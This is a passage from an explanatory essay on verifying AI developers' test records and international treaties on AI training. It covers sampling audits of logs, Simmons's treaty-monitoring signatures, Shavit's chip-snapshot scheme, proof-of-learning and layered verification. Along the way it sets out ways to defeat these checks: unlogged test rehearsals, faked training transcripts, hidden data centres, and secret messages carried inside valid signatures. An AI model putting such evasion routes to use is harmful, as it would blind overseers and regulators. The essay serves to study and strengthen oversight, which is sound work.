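Reilly acknowledges that his statement doesn't detect omissions. He advises readers to compare the register with independent evidence, such as payments to suppliers, network traffic and the list of applications employees log in to. This comparison is the strongest remedy for unlogged events, because the evidence doesn't depend on the recorder that missed them.

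Computing bills are one source of evidence of unfiled runs. If each run uses 100,000 tokens, the 20 filed runs should account for 2 million tokens, and a bill for 6 million suggests 60 runs. The comparison works only if the meter covers the test alone, because an extra 4 million tokens would go unnoticed in the bill for a large company's entire computing use. A better meter would count how often the practice network restarted, since staff should reset it before every run.

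An outside assessor who hosts the practice network could issue a new access key for each run and keep a list of the keys. This would make the counting rule much more useful, because the number of attempts would come from the assessor instead of the developer. Staff could still rehearse on a copy of the network that the assessor doesn't know about. Employees are the most likely source of information about such rehearsals. An engineer may know only that she ran the test on a day when the log shows no runs, but that is enough for a regulator to start asking questions.

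### Checking a sample

With an independent list of events, a regulator can test a large log without comparing every entry. Suppose a share *q* of the events on the list is missing from the log. An event picked at random is in the log with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* such events are all in it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 2% of events are missing from the log and the regulator checks 150 events at random, the chance of finding at least one missing event is about 95%. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

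| Share of events missing from the log | Events to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The regulator has to choose the events at random, after the developer has committed to the log. Otherwise the developer could add the missing entries it expected the regulator to check.

Sampling is likely to find widespread gaps but can easily miss rare ones. If the developer left out one event in a thousand, checking 150 events would expose the omission only 14% of the time. If it hid a single serious incident among a million ordinary requests, the same check would have about a 0.015% chance of finding it. If a test has only 20 runs, the regulator should check all of them.

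The formula holds only if the list is independent of the log. A regulator who picks 150 entries from the log will find all 150 there, no matter how many events went unlogged. A list from the developer's job scheduler is only slightly better, because staff who bypass the recorder may bypass the scheduler too.

Independent lists exist for some AI records. Business customers can keep lists of the requests they send and could check a provider's log of outputs and refusals against them. Victims have records of some incidents, as Hugging Face had of the July attack. An assessor who tests a model over the internet has a complete list of her runs. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud company has a list of the jobs, or at least of the hours used.

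There is usually no such list when a developer runs a test on its own machines with its own staff. A developer would ordinarily run the 20-run test this way before release, and this is also when unfavourable runs are easiest to hide. A regulator could create a list by requiring an outside host for the practice network or an observer at the test, but neither would record a run elsewhere in the company. Covering those runs would require an account of all the developer's computing power, which so far has mainly been proposed for treaties between states.

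## Verification between states that do not trust each other

Treaties need a full account of computing power because rival states share almost none of the institutions that can check a record within one country. Suppose two states, A and B, agree not to allow the release of any model that breaks into the practice network in more than 2 of 20 runs. A developer in A files a record reporting 2 successes, and A's regulator accepts it. B has little reason to believe either of them. No court can order A to hand over the transcripts, and any registry in A answers to A's government. The chips used to attest the test may come from a company that one of the states controls. A permissioned ledger run by both states would preserve what each had declared, but wouldn't show that the declarations were true.

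### A seismic station on the host's soil

A state verifying a ban on nuclear tests wants seismometers near its rival's test sites, which means putting them on the rival's soil. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, examines this arrangement in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). He calls the state that houses the seismic station the host and the state that wants its readings the monitor, and assumes that both are deceitful. The monitor must know that the readings are genuine. The host must be able to read everything the station sends, or it will suspect the monitor of using the station to spy. If the monitor accuses the host of a test, third states must be able to judge the evidence, even though both sides have a motive to forge it.

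Plain readings won't do, because they travel over the host's cables and the host could replace an explosion with a quiet day.

Encryption lets the monitor detect forged messages. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives the example of a station that adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits with a key it shares with the monitor. If the host substitutes a different ciphertext, the chance that it decrypts to a string ending in 16 zeros is 1 in 65,536. But the host can't read the encrypted message, and it won't let a foreign device send secret messages from its territory.

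The monitor could give the host the key, but the host could then encrypt false readings. As a compromise, the station could use a new key for each message, and the monitor could reveal that key after receiving the message. The host could then read each message, but only once it was too late to stop it.

An authentication code lets the station send the reading *m* openly, with a tag computed from *m* and a shared key. The host can read *m*, but can't tell whether the tag is genuine or a coded message of the same length. The host would need the key to find out, and with the key it could forge readings. The code also wouldn't convince third states or a court that a reading is authentic.

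With a digital signature, the host can have the public key from the start. It checks each message before letting it leave the country, and can't forge one because the private key stays in the station. The remaining question is who else has the private key. If the monitor built the station, it may have kept a copy and could frame the host. The host could also disown a genuine reading by claiming that the official in charge of the keys had defected.

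Simmons's answer is to chain several authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied. In simplified form, the host, the monitor and a third state each put a signing unit in the station:

*s*₁ = Sign_host(*m*)

*s*₂ = Sign_monitor(*m* ‖ *s*₁)

*s*₃ = Sign_third(*m* ‖ *s*₁ ‖ *s*₂)

A reading counts only if all three signatures are valid. The monitor can't frame the host without the host's key, and the host can't alter a reading to hide an explosion without the monitor's key. If the host publishes its key to cast doubt on an embarrassing reading, the other two signatures still authenticate it. An undetectable forgery would require all three signers to collude.

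Simmons assumes that the station works and that the parties can cheat only by manipulating its data. The engineers therefore had to protect the instrument too. They designed it to sit in a steel tube at the bottom of a borehole filled with concrete, where the seismometer would record any attempt to dig it up. To reassure a state that didn't build the equipment, the builder can make 20 identical units and let that state choose 19 to dismantle. If the builder has sabotaged one unit, and dismantling it would reveal this, that unit has a 1 in 20 chance of being installed.

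The host can still cut the cable. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes more recent Sandia monitoring devices that sign data at the source, number every message and destroy the private key if someone tampers with the case. The numbering reveals how many messages are missing, but the host can still claim that a storm caused the loss.

The network that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty adopted these ideas. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), also from Sandia, recommended public-key methods because many states would rely on the data. Stations now sign their readings, and when the international data centre looks for explosions, it excludes data with a failed signature. Another Sandia paper, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), raised the concern that the data centre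 could be a single point of failure.

### Secret messages inside valid signatures

Simmons also found that a signature can carry a secret message. In the late 1970s the United States considered moving 100 missiles among 1,000 silos so that a Soviet first strike couldn't target them. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether the silo held a missile, which would let Moscow count the missiles without learning where they were. Ten extra bits hidden in the signature would be enough to identify the silo.

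In Simmons's simplest example, the signer secretly has two private keys that match the same public key, and sends one hidden bit with each message by choosing which key to use. He showed that two signature schemes of the time could hide as much information as they openly carried. Many later schemes use a new random number for each signature, which makes hiding data easy. The signer can try random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature encode the silo's number, which takes about 1,000 attempts, and the host sees only a valid signature.

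The same trick could work with AI chips. If B supplied a device that signed records in A's data centre, the device could leak ten bits per signature, enough to reveal a 256-bit key protecting a model's weights after 26 signatures. A treaty should therefore require a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message.

### Fingerprints of a training run

A uranium centrifuge can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and AI chips can likewise train useful or harmful models. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that the two kinds of training look much the same from outside. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and inspectors then check the declared facilities. Shavit proposes a similar system for large training runs, which would work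 as follows between A and B.

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses it and copies its share of the model's weights, *ω*, to storage that A controls. It stores the hash *h* = H(*ω*) where only that software can write. (At fixed times, A could swap in innocent weights just beforehand.)
2. A's developer keeps a training transcript *T* = (*M*, *D*, *W*), where *M* is the settings, including the random seed, *D* is the training data in order, and *W* is the checkpoints, copies of the weights saved along the way. It gives B hashes of the transcript that matches each snapshot.
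3. B's inspectors pick chips at random. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. The two sides jointly check that the transcript would have produced *ω*. If it did, B can find out whether the run broke the rules.

The inspectors have to see the chips because A can undermine remote attestation by attacking the hardware in private, with unlimited time. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could find.

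B doesn't need to inspect every chip. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to about 10²⁵ operations, and A's developer goes on for as many again, using 314 of its 100,000 chips for a year. (Shavit's figures are for Nvidia's H100, running at full efficiency.) If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the 314 will have one from the past 30 days. A randomly chosen chip contains evidence of the violation with probability

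*q* = (314 / 100,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.3%

B has to inspect 771 chips a year to have a 90% chance of exposing the run, according to the same sampling formula used for missing log entries.

Small training runs are much harder to catch than large ones. With 10 million H100s in the world, inspectors would have to check 2.4 million chips a year to find runs the size of GPT-3's, but only 58 to find runs about 40,000 times larger. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could police runs of 10²⁵ operations worldwide, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. He assumes that there are 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that each inspector does 1,000 inspections a year. Ten times as many chips would require about ten times as many inspectors.

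Data centres also use these chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish that work from AI. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and sampling would show B only that A hadn't broken the rules on the others. B also has to trust the company that writes the chips' software, which A may control.

### Recomputing part of the run

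Repeating a whole training run to check its transcript would cost as much as the run itself. The saved checkpoints make a cheaper check possible. Each checkpoint should follow from the one before:

*w*ᵢ = Train(*w*ᵢ₋₁, *D*ᵢ, *M*)

B picks some segments at random and reruns them. If the run has 1,000 segments and A's developer falsified 50, rerunning 60 takes 6% of the original computation and gives B a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If only one segment is false, the chance is 6%. Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2021 as "proof of learning".

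A rerun rarely gives exactly the same weights, because rounding differs between chips. B therefore has to accept small differences, which a cheat can exploit. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang and colleagues faked transcripts for models they hadn't trained, using a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. They concluded that nobody could make the check provably secure without a better understanding of how training works.

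Two later results are more encouraging. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the fact that a model temporarily does unusually well on data it has just been trained on. If a checkpoint does not do unusually well on the data the developer declares for the preceding segment of training, the developer probably used other data. Combined with a random seed that the developer must commit to in advance, the paper's tests caught every attack then known from research on proof of learning. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got exactly matching results from three types of Nvidia chip by computing at higher precision and recording how numbers were rounded. That would let B reject any difference at all, but the largest language model they tested had only 117 million parameters.

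*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists tests for deceptive code and data as an open problem. The rerun also needs a site that both states accept, because A won't send its weights and data to B, and B won't accept a rerun on A's machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

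If the states did build one, they could use it for more than transcripts. Once B knew which weights a training run produced, they could load those weights there and carry out the 20 break-in runs together, instead of arguing about A's record of the runs.

### Accounting for the remaining chip-hours

A transcript accounts for one training run. To show that there were no others, A has to account for the rest of its computing time. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The data centre declares its jobs, B verifies as many as it can, and the two sides compare the total with what the chips could have done:

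unexplained time = available chip-hours − verified chip-hours

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If B can verify 96% of them, 288,000 remain unverified. On Shavit's figures, 10²⁵ operations take about 2.75 million chip-hours, so one month's unverified time isn't enough, but the developer could save its progress each month and finish within ten months. B therefore has to add up the unverified time over years and across all of A's data centres.

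A developer could also hide a forbidden run by overstating how long its permitted jobs took. Baker and colleagues want a way to predict how efficiently a given job should run and how much power it should draw. B could then question a job that reportedly took twice as long as it should. They also consider the possibility of a developer repeating the same operations.

### Six layers of verification

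Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three depend on equipment and three on people. Scher and Thiergart's estimates help show how soon some of them might be ready.

| Layer | How it would work | What could defeat it | Preparation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | A chip supplier that works for the other side, or physical attacks | Basic features exist, but secure versions need new designs, and states may have to replace old chips |
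| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Hidden functions in the taps, or data disguised as permitted work | Under two years to design and test one related device, then time to fit it to existing chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total use, and secure computers rerun some declared jobs | Code and data designed to fool the rerun | Research on unsolved problems, then manufacture and installation |
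| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected, confidential channel | A small group of loyal accomplices | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff who lie well | Little |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Good secrecy, or evidence that an agency can't show to others | Agencies already do this work |

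The two-year estimate is for one version of a FlexHEG, a tamper-resistant processor that is attached to an AI chip and can, for instance, compare the chip's memory with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the mechanisms they studied to need years of research. Most of the exceptions involve admitting inspectors, who could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host agreed.

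Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but a slower connection to everything else, fast enough to send out a model's answers but too slow for joint training with other groups. Inspectors could check the limit without seeing any code, and implementing it would probably need only minor changes to existing technology.

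Several layers are better than one because A would have to defeat all of them. If each has only a 30% chance of exposing a violation and the chances are independent, six together have an 88% chance. But the layers aren't entirely independent. Network taps and analog sensors may both need a computing cluster that both sides trust, so a flaw in the cluster could disable both. The three personnel layers are all weak against a project with a few well-chosen staff. If the six layers amount to only three independent ones, the chance falls to 66%.

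Most of this remains a plan. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and they list pilot programmes as work still to do. Trask and colleagues have since tried one component, in a confidential test of a Google model. Scher and Thiergart want states to evaluate each other's models in a similar way. But the trial ran in Google's own cloud, which a rival state would be unlikely to accept, and it didn't look for undeclared training.

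### Chips that nobody declares

A hidden data centre does not appear in any of these logs. The 314 chips in the example would fit in 40 servers, at the usual eight chips per server, so a violation might take up only one room. Scher and Thiergart add that several sites can train a model together, so inspectors might have to monitor data centres with as few as 5,000 chips, or even fewer.

Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips rather than looking for buildings. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and then check that they stay where their owners declare them. Shavit's random inspections serve the same purpose, because an owner who has secretly resold a chip can't show it to inspectors. To find chips that inspectors miss, Baker and colleagues rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

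Tracking new chips does not account for those already in use. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. He accepts that these chips limit his system to detecting training runs above a certain size, and that once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

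The reply therefore works best for treaties about the very largest models. A run of 10²⁸ operations would need more than 300,000 H100s running for a year, far more than anyone could easily hide. The reply is weaker if better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that future agreements may also have to cover how developers refine and use models after the main training run.

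### Inspection as espionage

States have long suspected inspectors of spying. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the Soviet Union regarded attempts to verify military activities without disarmament as equivalent to espionage. An AI developer has a similar worry, because an inspector who copied its model's weights would be stealing the product of the whole training run.

The proposals try to limit what inspectors see. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors read hashes from the chips, and A can remove the storage and send the servers to a neutral site instead of admitting inspectors to its data centre. Baker and colleagues would keep the analysis confidential, vet the taps and sensors thoroughly, and exempt small-scale computing. They also worry about abuse of power, and suggest requiring approval from several parties for any mechanism that can enforce rules as well as check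 them.

Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe a device for monitoring nuclear warheads called the Red Box. It confirms that data came from authentic equipment, signs them and passes them to the host, which reviews them before forwarding them to the monitor. A could review data from its chips in the same way, provided that the signatures had no room for hidden messages.

Scher and Thiergart argue that states can often make up for missing technology by allowing more access, such as physical inspections. That would make an early agreement possible, but it would expose more of A's secrets than the taps and secure processors now being developed would. Whether A agrees probably depends on what it gets in return. Shavit cites the START treaties as a precedent. Under them, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same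 limits.

If A refuses an inspection, Shavit and Baker and colleagues would treat the refusal as a sign of guilt. But no court could fine A for refusing, so B's main remedy would be to stop complying with the limits itself.
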